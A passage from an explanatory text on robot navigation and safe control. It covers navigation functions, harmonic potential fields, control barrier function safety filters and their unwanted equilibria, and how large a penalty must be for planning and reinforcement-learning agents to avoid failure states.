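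This works directly for *star-shaped* obstacles, which have a centre from which a straight line can reach every other point of the obstacle without leaving it. Every convex shape is star-shaped, including the garden wall. A U is not, but it consists of three overlapping bars that are. *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces* (Rimon and Koditschek, 1990) treats such obstacles as trees of stars. Its transformation shrinks the outermost pieces into the pieces they are attached to, and repeats this until a single star remains. A further transformation turns that star into a disc. In the resulting field, a robot that starts inside a U follows the slope out. In a simulated floor plan with three internal obstacles, the deepest of which needed four rounds of shrinking, the field had only one minimum, plus one saddle point near each obstacle.

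Rimon and Koditschek (1992), in *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions*, state that a navigation function exists for any robot and any obstacle course, but they have formulas only for spaces they know how to deform into a disc with round holes.

### The price

The method needs a perfect map, which Rimon and Koditschek themselves call an unrealistic assumption. If the delivery robot meets a parked van that is missing from its map, the guarantee no longer holds. A path planner with the same map could also find a route, and researchers had solved that problem in general by 1988. A navigation function has the advantage of covering the whole free space, so a robot that someone knocks off course can follow the slope from its new position without planning again.

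The map is harder to obtain for a robot arm because the arm moves through a space of joint angles, where an obstacle's shape depends only indirectly on the shape of the room. LaValle (2020), in *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek*, considers this the main difficulty in complicated, high-dimensional problems.

Choosing k is also difficult. The proof shows that a large enough value exists, but the safe bound depends on the whole layout and grows as the margin ε shrinks. *Safe Navigation in Cluttered Environments Via Spline-Based Harmonic Potential Fields* (Nicu, Stoican and colleagues, 2026) calls such bounds impractical.

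Choosing a very large k to be safe makes parts of the field nearly flat. In the example with the two pillars, k = 4 removes the trap nine units short of the centres, but φ there is about 0.9999992 and its slope is about one ten-millionth per unit. A motor that turned this slope into a force would hardly move the robot. Using a larger unit of length helps, and so does following the slope's direction at a fixed speed. But higher parameters also push the valleys that lead around the obstacles closer to the obstacles' edges. In Rimon and Koditschek's 1990 simulations, the valleys ran so close that the slope changed too abruptly for a real controller. Lower parameters brought the valleys back, but the theory requires high ones to rule out traps.

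A similar trade-off appears in statistics. *Sampling with Shielded Langevin Monte Carlo Using Navigation Potentials* (Zilberstein, Segarra and Chamon, 2025) describes a way to draw random points from a probability distribution while keeping them out of forbidden regions. The standard method, Langevin Monte Carlo, moves a point toward higher probability and adds a random kick at every step. The shielded version replaces the slope of the distribution with that of a navigation function, whose exponent α corresponds to k. It also shrinks the kicks to zero at the obstacles, because a kick of constant size could move a point across the edge. The paper assumes convex obstacles that do not overlap, a known formula for each obstacle, and a distribution whose logarithm is concave (roughly, one with a single peak).

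One of their tests went beyond the last assumption by using two peaks, along with two circular obstacles. With α = 1, the samples followed the distribution well. With α = 0.1, the repulsion drove them away from the peaks, and with α = 7 they collected on the edges of the obstacles. At an edge, β is zero, which cancels both the pull toward the peaks and the random kicks. Only the repulsion remains, and a large α makes it weak. So a large exponent removes traps for a robot in an exact field, but it can make samples stick in a simulation that moves in steps.

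Zilberstein and colleagues also say that a navigation function must have the goal as its only stationary point. The saddle count shows that this is impossible once there is an obstacle. Their method doesn't depend on this condition, since random kicks move samples off saddle points.

### Harmonic fields and the random walk

A *harmonic* function u satisfies Laplace's equation, which in the plane is

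∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² = 0

If the surface curves upward in one direction, it curves downward by the same amount in the perpendicular direction. The value at any point also equals the average value on any circle centered on it, as long as the circle and its interior lie in the free space. A minimum inside the free space would have to be both lower than its surroundings and equal to their average, which is impossible. No parameter has to be large for this to hold.

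The solution u of the equation can be read as a probability. Suppose the free space is divided into small squares and a walker steps north, south, east or west with equal probability until it hits an obstacle or the goal. Then u is the probability that it hits an obstacle first, so u is 1 on an obstacle and 0 at the goal. From any other square, the first step leads to one of four neighbours with equal probability, so u is the average of its values on those neighbours, which is Laplace's equation on a grid. A robot that moves downhill on u therefore moves to the neighbouring square from which a random walk is most likely to reach the goal before an obstacle. On a continuous plane, the goal has to be a small disc, because a random path has no chance of hitting a single point.

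A corridor one square wide has three free squares between a dead end and the goal. Starting from the dead end, the values of u on these squares are 55/56, 52/56 and 41/56, and u is 0 at the goal. The middle square's value is the average of its four neighbours' values, which are 55/56, 41/56 and 1 for each of the two walls. The values stay the same if the corridor bends, even if the way out first leads away from the goal. Like the value function, u depends on the whole map.

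Harmonic fields can also be nearly flat. A walker at the dead end of this corridor reaches the goal safely with probability 1/56. If the corridor has ten free squares instead of three, the probability is 1 in 564,719, and the difference in u between the last two squares is about five millionths. A computer that solves the equation approximately may fail to find the direction of the slope there.

A harmonic function cannot itself satisfy all four of Rimon and Koditschek's conditions, because they require a minimum inside the free space. Loizou (2011), in *Closed Form Navigation Functions Based on Harmonic Potentials*, gets around this by letting the potential fall to minus infinity at the goal. The method first deforms a known two-dimensional map so that each obstacle shrinks to a single point pⱼ, and then uses

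potential = k ln|p − g| − ln|p − p₁| − … − ln|p − p_M|

The logarithm of distance is harmonic in the plane, so the sum is harmonic too. A squashing step like Rimon and Koditschek's then sets the value to 0 at the goal and 1 at the boundaries.

Apart from a factor of 2, this potential is the logarithm of Rimon and Koditschek's cost for obstacles of radius zero. The false minima in their field come from the obstacles' radii, which make the sum of the second derivatives positive. Once the obstacles are points, any k of at least M + 1 gives a field without false minima. An engineer can add or remove obstacles without searching for a new safe k, though k occasionally has to be increased if a stationary point is degenerate. The deformation still requires the obstacles' locations.

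### Choosing a route

In Khatib's field, changing the penalty weight moved the trap. In a harmonic field, designers can use the weights to choose a route instead. Wang, Guo and Guo (2025), in *Customize Harmonic Potential Fields via Hybrid Optimization over Homotopic Paths*, give each point obstacle its own weight wⱼ and the goal a weight w_g. They show that the robot reaches the goal from almost every start if

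w_g ≥ w₁ + … + w_M + 1

Within this limit, the weights can be varied freely, and they determine which side of each obstacle the robot passes. Two paths belong to the same class if one can be gradually reshaped into the other without crossing an obstacle. The program adjusts the weights until the robot's path belongs to the class the user wants. In one run with six obstacles, the weights changed gradually, but the path jumped to the other side of an obstacle four times. Each jump happened as the path passed near a saddle point, where a tiny change determines whether the robot goes left or right.

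Wang and colleagues assume a flat, fully known workspace whose obstacles are trees of rounded squares. With six obstacles, there are 64 combinations of passing left or right, and the program found fields for 17 of them in 33 seconds. The number of combinations doubles with each added obstacle, so finding every possible route soon takes a lot of computation. Building a field for a single chosen route takes much less. In an office with 24 modelled obstacles, it took 6.7 seconds on average, and a wheeled robot then followed such fields in five trials.

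Nicu and colleagues' program splits a known two-dimensional map into polygonal cells and uses an ordinary graph search to choose a sequence of cells from start to target. Each cell gets its own harmonic field, with the value −1 along most of the exit side and 0 on the other sides. They build each field on a disc, where its depth at a point is roughly the probability that a random walk from there first reaches the edge at the exit. Splines, smooth curves made of short pieces, round off the change from −1 to 0.

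In Nicu and colleagues' example, with 10 obstacles and 41 cells, the robot crossed seven cells to reach the target. The overall control effort was almost the same as with an earlier method whose values changed more sharply along the edge, but near the corners of the cells, the largest change in velocity that the field required was 51 percent smaller. A harmonic field alone does not keep a robot with momentum inside its cell. They therefore need an extra condition that limits how fast the robot may approach any side other than the exit, and a further program has to correct the command if the controller does not meet that condition.

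### A guarantee without a map

All these fields depend on a map. Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *A Smooth Penalty-Based Feedback Law for Reactive Obstacle Avoidance with Convergence Guarantees*, need only the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, which a robot can measure as it moves. They penalise the robot's velocity instead of its position. Let u₀ be the velocity that an ordinary controller would choose, for example straight toward the goal, and let η be the direction pointing directly away from the nearest obstacle. At each moment the robot uses the velocity u that minimises

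½|u − u₀|² + ½ψ (u · η)²

Here ψ is a penalty weight that changes as the robot moves. It is zero far from obstacles or when u₀ leads clearly away from them, and it grows without limit as the robot approaches a set safety margin while heading toward the obstacle. At the minimum, the part of u₀ along η is divided by 1 + ψ, and the rest stays the same. If a robot is moving at 0.8 metres per second along a wall and 0.6 toward it, the approach speed falls to 0.3 with ψ = 1 and to 0.06 with ψ = 9. At the margin the approach speed is zero, and the robot slides along the wall at 0.8. The penalty never pushes the robot backward, so it doesn't block a doorway wider than the robot and its margins.

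Smaili and Berkane prove that the robot never crosses the margin, whatever the ordinary controller commands or the obstacle's shape. They assume that the robot is round and carries out velocity commands exactly. They also assume that, near each obstacle, the closest point is unique and the distance varies smoothly. An inside corner of a room can violate the assumption of a unique closest point, because two walls may be equally close.

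The robot may still not reach the goal. If the ordinary controller descends a potential such as the distance to the goal, the robot ends up either at the goal or at a point on the margin where descending the potential would take it straight into the obstacle. By the curvature rule, such a point is unstable if the edge of the safety margin curves more sharply than the potential's level curve. If all such points are unstable in this way, the robot reaches the goal from almost every start. In three dimensions, it is enough for the edge to curve this sharply in one sideways direction, whereas earlier results required it in every direction. A lamp post therefore meets the condition because it is round horizontally, even though it is straight vertically. The delivery robot would still slow down smoothly in front of the garden wall and stay there, because the wall is flat.

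## Replacing the penalty with a constraint

At the safety margin, Smaili and Berkane's penalty amounts to a ban on moving closer to an obstacle. A *safety filter*, a module between the controller and the motors, imposes this ban directly. It lets safe commands through and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. An engineer can add one to an existing controller without choosing a penalty weight. But the robot can still get stuck, often in the same kinds of places as in a potential field.

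### The condition and the correction

Many safety filters use a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the robot's state that is positive in the interior of the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative in the forbidden set. For a slow robot, h can simply be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter allows h to fall, but only at a limited rate:

dh/dt ≥ −α h

Here α is a positive number. As h shrinks, so does the maximum rate at which it can fall, and at h = 0 it cannot fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

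At every moment the filter solves a small optimisation problem. If u₀ is the controller's command, the motors receive the command u that minimises

|u − u₀|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h

If u₀ already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds just enough push away from the obstacle to meet the condition.

The function h qualifies only if every safe state has at least one command that meets the condition. Distance alone fails this test for a fast, heavy robot, because no brakes can stop it in time when it is one centimetre from a wall. Its designer needs an h that also depends on speed, and must choose α too. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a large α restricts the controller less but makes the filter more short-sighted, while a small α makes it cautious earlier.

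### A disc and a wall

Suppose a robot controls its own velocity and its goal is at (10, 0). The controller commands a velocity equal to the vector from the robot to the goal, the same pull as in the earlier examples. A disc of radius 1 centred at (5, 0) is in the way. Let h be the robot's distance from the disc's edge, and let α = 4.

On the axis, h is 4 − x, so the filter caps the forward speed at 4(4 − x). At the start, the controller commands a speed of 10, which is below the cap of 16, so the filter does nothing. At x = 2, the command and the cap are both 8. At x = 3, the command is 7 and the cap is 4. At (4, 0), the controller still commands a forward speed of 6, but the cap is zero, so the robot stops.

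This happens only if the robot arrives exactly on the axis, because the point (4, 0) is a saddle point. If the robot arrives at an angle θ off the axis, measured from the disc's centre, the filter removes only the part of the command that points into the disc. The rest moves the robot along the edge at a speed of 5 sin θ, so a small angle doubles about every 0.14 time units. The robot slides round to about (5.2, 1), where the way to the goal is clear.

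If a flat wall replaces the disc, (4, 0) becomes a trap. The wall's face is at x = 4 and extends three units to either side of the axis. In front of it, the filter caps only the forward speed, and the sideways velocity is still −y, which brings the robot back to the axis. The trap catches every robot whose straight path to the goal crosses the face. Among robots that start at x = 0, those are the ones within five units of the axis.

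The curvature rule from potential fields still applies, with the obstacle's edge as the level curve. The pull at (4, 0) is 6 and the goal is 6 units away, so the sideways curvature is 6 × (1/6 − 1) = −5 for the disc and 6 × 1/6 = +1 for the wall.

With this controller, the filter also never lets the robot's distance to the goal increase. Reaching the end of the wall from (4, 0) would raise that distance from 6 to about 6.7, so the robot cannot get there. Changing α doesn't help. With α = 1 the filter slows the robot from the start instead of from x = 2, but the robot still ends up at (4, 0).

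In *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020) compared a filter with Khatib's potential field in a simulation with two round obstacles. With Khatib's field, the robot reached its goal at cut-off distances of 1 and 0.25, got stuck at 0.5, and began to oscillate at 0.1. With the filter, it reached the goal without oscillating at every α they tried.

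They then gave a quadrotor a goal five metres ahead and tested both methods on five layouts. In real flights, the filter took it through a doorway 0.7 metres wide, where a tuned potential field failed. Neither method got the quadrotor to its goal when a wide wall stood in the way. In simulation, the potential field made it oscillate in front of the wall, while the filter brought it to a smooth stop.

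The comparison also shows that the guarantee depends on the model of the robot. Singletary and colleagues took a filter designed for a robot that controls its velocity exactly and applied it to a simulated robot with inertia. The filter kept the robot safe with α at 0.5 and 1, but not at 2.

### Where a filtered robot gets stuck

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give a general equation for these unwanted equilibria. They assume that the controller would bring the system to its goal from anywhere if there were no filter. For a robot that controls its own velocity, and a filter that counts changes in every direction equally, a point is an unwanted equilibrium exactly when

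h = 0 and u₀ = δ∇h, for some δ < 0

The gradient ∇h points away from the forbidden set, so the second condition means the command points straight into the set. At (4, 0) on the disc, ∇h is (−1, 0) and u₀ is (6, 0), which gives δ = −6. On the far side, at (6, 0), the command also lies along the gradient, but δ is +4, so the robot drives away. For other machines, the equation replaces ∇h with the closest approximation the motors can produce.

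These points must lie on the boundary. A robot at rest has dh/dt = 0, and dh/dt = −αh whenever the filter is correcting a command. Both can hold only if h = 0.

The equation doesn't contain α, and it uses only the direction of ∇h. *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to prove that the choice of h makes no difference. Any two valid barrier functions for the same safe set have gradients at right angles to its boundary, so the gradients can differ there only in length. If we describe the disc with h = r² − 1 instead of r − 1, where r is the distance to its centre, the gradient at (4, 0) doubles and δ changes from −6 to −3, but the robot still stops at the same point. A designer therefore cannot remove a trap by choosing a different h for the same obstacle.

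Mestres and colleagues also count the unwanted equilibria in the plane. If the forbidden set is bounded and in one piece, and each unwanted equilibrium is either stable (a trap) or a saddle point, there are l saddle points and l − 1 traps for some whole number l ≥ 1. The count resembles the one for navigation functions, which also leaves at least one saddle point. The disc has l = 1. The wall, with its corners slightly rounded, has l = 2, with a trap in the middle of its face and a saddle point at each end.

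If the safe set is bounded instead, like the inside of a room, the number of unwanted equilibria is even, and half of them are traps. It can be zero, but an empty room is no guarantee of that. One of Mestres and colleagues' examples is a round room of radius √10 centred at (0, 2), with the goal at (0, 0) and nothing in between. The controller is

u₀ = (−5x + 8y, −2x + 3y)

Without walls, the robot would reach the goal from anywhere, but by a roundabout route. From (3, 3), which is on the wall, it would swing out to about x = 5.7 before coming back. The controller's command at (3, 3) is (9, 3), which points straight into the wall, so the filter cancels it and the robot stays there. A controller that headed straight for the goal would not get stuck in this room.

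### Oscillation and runaway

A filtered system can also keep moving without reaching its goal. Mestres and colleagues prove that, in the plane, a large enough α rules out *limit cycles*, closed loops that the system follows forever. Every bounded path then ends at the goal or at an unwanted equilibrium.

With three state variables, limit cycles can occur for any value of α. In their example, a ball of radius 1 lies two units from the goal, and the unfiltered state spirals in toward the line through the goal and the ball's centre. On the far side of the ball, the filter can keep the state circling forever on a ring of radius 0.92. This loop is unstable, so a state slightly inside the ring drifts to the point on the ball farthest from the goal and gets trapped there, while a state slightly outside moves past the ball.

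Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, found a more practical concern, a stable cycle. Their system has three state variables, a flat boundary and a controller that works well by itself. Every path they computed from outside a narrow region around the goal ended in the same oscillation. Unlike CARMEL, which oscillated because its motors responded late, this system oscillates without any delay, alternating between the controller's own commands and the filter's corrections.

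Runaway is possible because the filter constrains only h. Choi and colleagues point out that the other state variables can grow without limit while h stays positive. Kiss and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a car. The filter adds steering to keep the car's *sideslip*, the angle between where it points and where it is going, from exceeding 2 degrees on one side. Without the filter, the modelled car always straightens out, though its sideslip may pass 2 degrees on the way.

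Below 12.9 metres per second, the filtered car also recovers from every state. At 30 metres per second, with α = 2 and no initial sideslip, it recovers only if it starts out turning at between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range, the filter still enforces the limit, but it steers harder and harder and the car turns ever faster. As this continued, the linear model would stop describing a real car's tyres, so the example shows only how the failure begins.

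For linear systems with two state variables and a single control input that acts directly on h, which of the two cases occurs depends on the sign of the rate at which the state moves along the boundary while the filter holds it there. If the rate is negative, the state settles and the system reaches its goal from every start, for any α. If it is positive, the filter creates a saddle point on the boundary, and some starts lead to runaway.

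With more state variables, the system may not reach its goal even if the controller and the filtered motion are each stable, as the oscillating example shows. Mestres, Mousavi and Ames (2026), in *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, prove that the system reaches its goal from every starting point if a single bowl-shaped measure of distance to the goal decreases under both.

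Runaway is easier to prevent when the forbidden set is bounded, as with an isolated obstacle. Mestres and colleagues show that, in this case, a large enough α keeps all paths from any chosen bounded region bounded. But for every linear machine with fewer controls than state variables, they can construct a safe set in which no safe controller prevents runaway from every starting point.

### Training the controller with its filter

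Since the traps depend on the controller's commands at the boundary, a different controller can remove some of them. Take the flat wall again, and change the command from (10 − x, −y) to

u₀ = (10 − x, 10 − x − y)

In open space, this controller still reaches the goal, because the added term vanishes as x approaches 10. At the wall, the sideways velocity is now 6 − y, so the robot slides left toward y = 6 and clears the end of the wall at y = 3. The trap and the saddle point at the left end are gone. One unwanted equilibrium remains, at the right-hand corner, and it is unstable. The new controller works because its bias to the left happens to suit this wall. If the wall reached seven units to the left, the robot would stop at y = 6.

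*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) finds such a controller automatically. The method keeps h fixed and adjusts the controller, α and the measure of how large a change to a command is. A program simulates the filtered robot from 512 starting points at a time. It scores each run by the robot's squared distance from the goal at the end, plus a smaller-weighted term for distance along the way, and changes the settings to lower the average score. After each training step, the controller would still reach the goal if there were no obstacles.

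They tested this on simulated robots that control their own velocity in the plane. Inside a round room, the initial controller produced two unwanted equilibria, one of them a trap, and training removed both. With a single round obstacle, training removed the trap, and every path shown reached the goal. The paths suggest that one unstable equilibrium remained on the obstacle's edge, which is the best possible result for a linear controller with a filter. In a walled area with five elliptical obstacles, the initial controller had three traps and one unstable equilibrium. After training, every remaining equilibrium except the goal was unstable.

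In all three tests the robot stayed in the safe set, so training improved its progress without weakening the constraint. But the evidence comes from sampled paths, and the theory guarantees only that training will approach a point where small changes no longer help, so training could settle on a controller that still has traps. Mestres and colleagues also describe a case, with a curved obstacle and a machine with one control input, in which every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal leaves the same trap. A nonlinear controller might avoid it.

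### Requiring progress as well

A valid filter keeps the robot from crossing the boundary, with no weight to trade safety against the task, but nothing in it requires the robot to reach its goal. An engineer can add such a requirement. Let V be half the squared distance to the goal, and require it to fall at a minimum rate:

dV/dt ≤ −γV

At (4, 0), in front of the wall, only forward motion lowers V, but the safety condition forbids it. No command satisfies both conditions, so the optimisation problem has no solution.

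Designers often get around this by letting the command violate a condition by some amount, called *slack*, and adding a weighted penalty for the slack to the objective. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that allowing slack in both conditions ensures a solution but guarantees neither safety nor progress. If only the progress condition has slack, the robot stays at (4, 0) however large the penalty weight. If the safety condition has slack too, the robot pushes into the wall at a speed that depends on the two weights, which the designer has to tune.

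Combining the two conditions can create further traps. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, found that these traps can appear even in a linear system with one convex forbidden set, and proposed an extended controller that avoids those on the boundary. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, worked out where all the equilibria can lie and proposed a modified optimisation problem. Mestres and colleagues note that designs combining the two conditions can also stop the system in the interior of the safe set, where a plain filter never creates an equilibrium.

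For the delivery robot, it would be simpler to leave progress toward the destination to a planner that sets intermediate goals, as Khatib recommended. The filter would then only have to keep the robot from clipping the corner of the garden wall.

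## Agents that plan ahead, and how large a penalty must be

A planner that searches a map gets the delivery robot around the garden wall, but it also finds any route where breaking a rule gains more than it loses. The agent's safety then depends on the size of the penalty.

### The cost of the remaining route

Suppose that every move has a positive cost and leads to one definite next state. Let V(s) be the lowest total cost of reaching the goal from state s, which is the value function with its sign reversed. Then

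V(s) = the smallest available value of [cost of a move + V(next state)]

The best move therefore lowers V by exactly the cost of that move. Every state that can reach the goal has such a move, so V has no false minimum, and an agent that always takes the best move cannot stop early or go round in circles. The argument works only if costs count in full, however late they come. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best choice for the agent in the row of six positions was to stay where it was.

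LaValle (2020), in *Navigation functions*, compares the method to leaving an unfamiliar airport terminal where gate numbers rise with distance from the exit. A traveller who keeps walking toward lower numbers gets out. To number the squares of a grid in this way, LaValle, in *Wavefront propagation algorithms*, gives the goal 0, every square one move away 1, their unnumbered neighbours 2, and so on. Here is the result for a small grid, where # marks a U-shaped wall, G is the goal and each move costs 1:

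```
 7   6   5   4   3   2
 8   #   #   #   2   1
 9  10  11   #   1   G
 8   #   #   #   2   1
 7   6   5   4   3   2
```

A robot on the square marked 11 is three squares from the goal in a straight line. Its one open neighbour is farther away, so a robot that reduces straight-line distance never leaves. A robot that follows the numbers moves to 10, then to 9, and out of the U. The squares above and below 9 are both marked 8. A smooth navigation function would have a saddle point somewhere near there, but a planner on a grid can pick either square.

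The guarantee concerns the moves the agent can make. V counts manoeuvres, and a parking space one metre to the side of a car may be several manoeuvres away. V therefore has to cover every combination of position, heading and speed that matters, and there are soon too many of these to list. A map of 1,000 by 1,000 squares has a million states, but an arm with six joints and 100 positions per joint has a trillion.

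### Short horizons

Many planners save computation by looking only N moves ahead. Suppose the robot on the grid considers every plan of up to N moves, chooses the one that ends nearest the goal in a straight line, makes the first move and plans again. The robot starts at a distance of 3. It has to make seven moves on its way out before it gets any closer, when it reaches one of the squares marked 4, at a distance of about 2.8. The robot therefore leaves if N = 7 but stays where it is if N = 6, because no plan of six moves or fewer ends closer to the goal than its starting square.

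Controllers often add up the distance to the goal after every move, not just at the end. The moves the robot spends farther away then count against the detour, which lowers the total only when N is at least 12, one move more than the whole route to the goal. This is still a trap in the environment, the kind that stopped ordinary MPPI in front of wide obstacles.

One remedy is a longer horizon, and another is to score the end of each plan by V instead of straight-line distance. Looking one move ahead is then enough, since the robot at 11 can see that its neighbour has a 10. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) states the general result that a plan of any length gives the same decisions as an unlimited one if its end is scored by the true value function and no further constraints apply beyond the horizon.

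The true value function is usually unknown, but a neural network can approximate it. In *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025) simulated a point that had to get around an obstacle while planning ten steps ahead. It got stuck in the obstacle's corner. They then solved the ten-step problem from 2,500 sampled positions, trained a small network to predict the resulting costs, and used the network to score the ends of the plans in the next round. Each round extends the network's predictions by about ten steps, so after 100 rounds they cover about 1,000. Training took 12 minutes, and with the network the same ten-step planner got around the obstacle.

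An error in the network can itself create a false minimum. Longer plans reduce this danger because they rely less on the network. In a pendulum test, Jordana and colleagues found that the total cost fell from 4.57 with a one-step horizon to 4.41 with a 20-step horizon. They also kept the obstacle as a constraint in the planner, so that a network error alone would not send the robot into the obstacle.

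### When a penalty works as a ban

If the designer replaces that constraint with a penalty, a perfect planner will enter the forbidden set whenever the gain is large enough. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out when a penalty can prevent this.

The *failure set* contains the states that the system should never visit. The *viability kernel* contains every state from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour towards a pedestrian one metre away has not failed yet, but it is outside the kernel. The constrained task is to earn the highest return using only controllers that never fail. The penalised task allows every controller and subtracts a penalty P when the system enters the failure set.

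They prove that if the penalty P is above some finite threshold P*, any controller that is optimal for the penalised task never fails from a state in the kernel, and is also optimal for the constrained task.

A safe controller never incurs the penalty, so its return is the same for every P. A controller that leaves the kernel is certain to fail within a limited time, so its return falls indefinitely as P grows. At some value of P, leaving becomes worse than staying safe. Raising P further lowers only the returns of controllers that leave, and doesn't change the ranking of the safe ones. Khatib's field behaves differently because its penalty also applies to positions near an obstacle, including those on good routes.

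One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. It earns −1 per unit of time while it drives along the shelf, 0 once it reaches the far end, and +1 per unit of time while it is falling off the near edge. This reward is deliberately bad, since it makes falling attractive. Let the drive to the far end take five time units and the fall one, and let a reward t time units away count for e^(−t) of its size. From the near edge,

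driving to the far end scores −0.99

falling scores 0.63 − 0.37P

The robot stays on the shelf if P is above about 4.42. If the fall takes three time units instead of one, the threshold rises to about 39, because a later penalty counts for less. The threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is unavoidable. Penalising the robot at the edge instead of at the floor would lower the threshold in the one-unit case from 4.42 to 1.63.

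The threshold also depends on the task reward. In another example, a satellite must settle at height 10 without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If it earns a reward only for being at rest at that height, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns a reward of 1 for being near that height at any speed, it can collect reward while heading for failure, and the penalty must be 111.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that each action has only one possible outcome, and that the system fails within a bounded time after leaving the kernel. Many smooth, continuous-time models of machines break the last assumption, because a state just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail. The theorem also covers only exactly optimal controllers. It is an open question whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network only approximates the controller. In practice, a very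 large penalty can make learning harder.

Some learning algorithms add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) shows that no finite penalty is then exactly equivalent to a strict ban, because the optimal policy gives every action at least a small probability. A large enough penalty makes the probability of unsafe actions as small as the designer likes, and above a finite threshold the most probable actions are the same as under a strict ban.

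The entropy bonus also keeps the agent away from danger, although nothing in the objective penalises being near it. An agent in the open on a grid has four safe moves, so its entropy can be as high as ln 4, about 1.39. Next to a cliff it has three, so the entropy of a safe policy can be at most ln 3, about 1.10. In the paper's cliff example, a stronger bonus moved the agent's most likely path farther from the edge and made it longer. The effect resembles Khatib's repulsion, but it comes from counting the agent's future options.

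### Calculating a sufficient penalty

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a bound that requires less knowledge of the system. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. They assume that a violation occurs within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state. After a violation, the agent receives a reward of −P at every later step.

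An agent that takes an unsafe action can earn at most r_max per step for H steps, followed by −P per step. An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min per step. With a discount factor γ, the safe choice is always better if

P > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, P has to exceed about 0.106 per step, or 10.6 in total when discounted to the moment of the violation. With H = 100, it has to exceed 1.73 per step. In tests on four simulated robots, the algorithm estimated r_min and r_max from experience and updated P as it learned. It earned at least as much reward as several methods that learn without a model of the system, with a fraction of their safety violations.

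The bound assumes deterministic outcomes, but an appendix outlines an extension to random ones. An action is acceptable if, with the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the probability of ever reaching a violation is below p. Any other action must lead to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. The new bound exists only if qγ^H is greater than p. With p = 1 percent, q = 50 percent and the other numbers as before, P has to exceed 1.24 instead of 0.106. Thomas and colleagues remark that q cannot be greater than p, which would make the condition impossible to meet. The condition can hold only if no action has a risk just above p.

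Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, build chance into the problem from the beginning. They define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of an unsafe ending as small as possible, even if that is not zero. Their *minmax penalty* is

penalty = (r_max − r_min) × diameter / controllability

or the largest ordinary cost per step, if that is greater. The *diameter* is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. *Controllability* measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of a safe ending. For each pair of policies, take the state where those probabilities differ most, and then take the smallest such difference among all pairs. It is 1 if every action has a certain outcome and a safe goal is reachable, and it approaches 0 as chance takes over.

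Their small example has a start, a middle state, a goal and an unsafe end. From the start, one action leads to the middle state, and then on to the goal, while the other leads to the unsafe end. Each move subtracts 1 from the agent's score, except that entering the unsafe end subtracts the penalty P. When each action has a certain outcome, the safe route subtracts 2 and the unsafe one subtracts P, so P has to exceed 2. The diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1, so the formula also gives 2.

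Now suppose that each move goes wrong with probability 25 percent. At the start, the agent then gets the result of the other action, and in the middle it stays where it is. The diameter is still 2, but the controllability falls to 0.5, and the formula gives 4. We can check this directly:

expected cost of the safer action = 0.25P + 1.75

expected cost of the riskier action = 0.75P + 0.58

The safer action has the lower total loss whenever P is above about 2.33, so the formula gives a sufficient penalty, but not the smallest one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any penalty smaller than the formula's makes the optimal policy unsafe, but with P = 3 the safer action has a loss of 2.5 and the riskier one 2.83.

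### When the agent cannot refuse

Even with a sufficient penalty, the agent in this example ends up in the unsafe state a quarter of the time. It still acts because, under the model's assumptions, a policy that never finishes accumulates unlimited costs, so waiting at the start for ever would be worse than any risk.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, obtain a similar result for tasks such as climbing Mount Everest, where no plan can exclude disaster. A *dead end* is a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. The agent incurs a penalty D if it reaches a dead end or gives up. They prove that when D is above some finite value, the optimal policies are those that maximise the probability of reaching the goal and, among these, minimise the expected cost of the successful runs.

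In their example, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. Another costs 1 but leads to a dead end half the time, so its expected cost is 1 + D/2, where D is the penalty for a dead end. The expected costs are equal at D = 4, and above that the agent takes the certain route. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D in general, but a value of 500 was large enough on all 21 of their test problems, most of which had unavoidable dead ends.

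In both models, a large penalty leads to careful action because refusing is at least as bad as failing. This reasoning doesn't apply to a delivery robot that can wait in its depot without penalty.

### When refusing is free

Suppose an agent can attempt a task or decline it and score 0. An attempt earns 1 with probability 1 − p and otherwise incurs the penalty P. Its expected score is

(1 − p) − pP

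Attempting the task pays only if

P < (1 − p)/p

If attempts fail 1 percent of the time, the threshold is 99, and with any larger penalty the agent does best by not acting. If they fail 0.1 percent of the time, the threshold is 999. Giving the agent more attempts doesn't change the threshold, because it multiplies the gains and losses equally.

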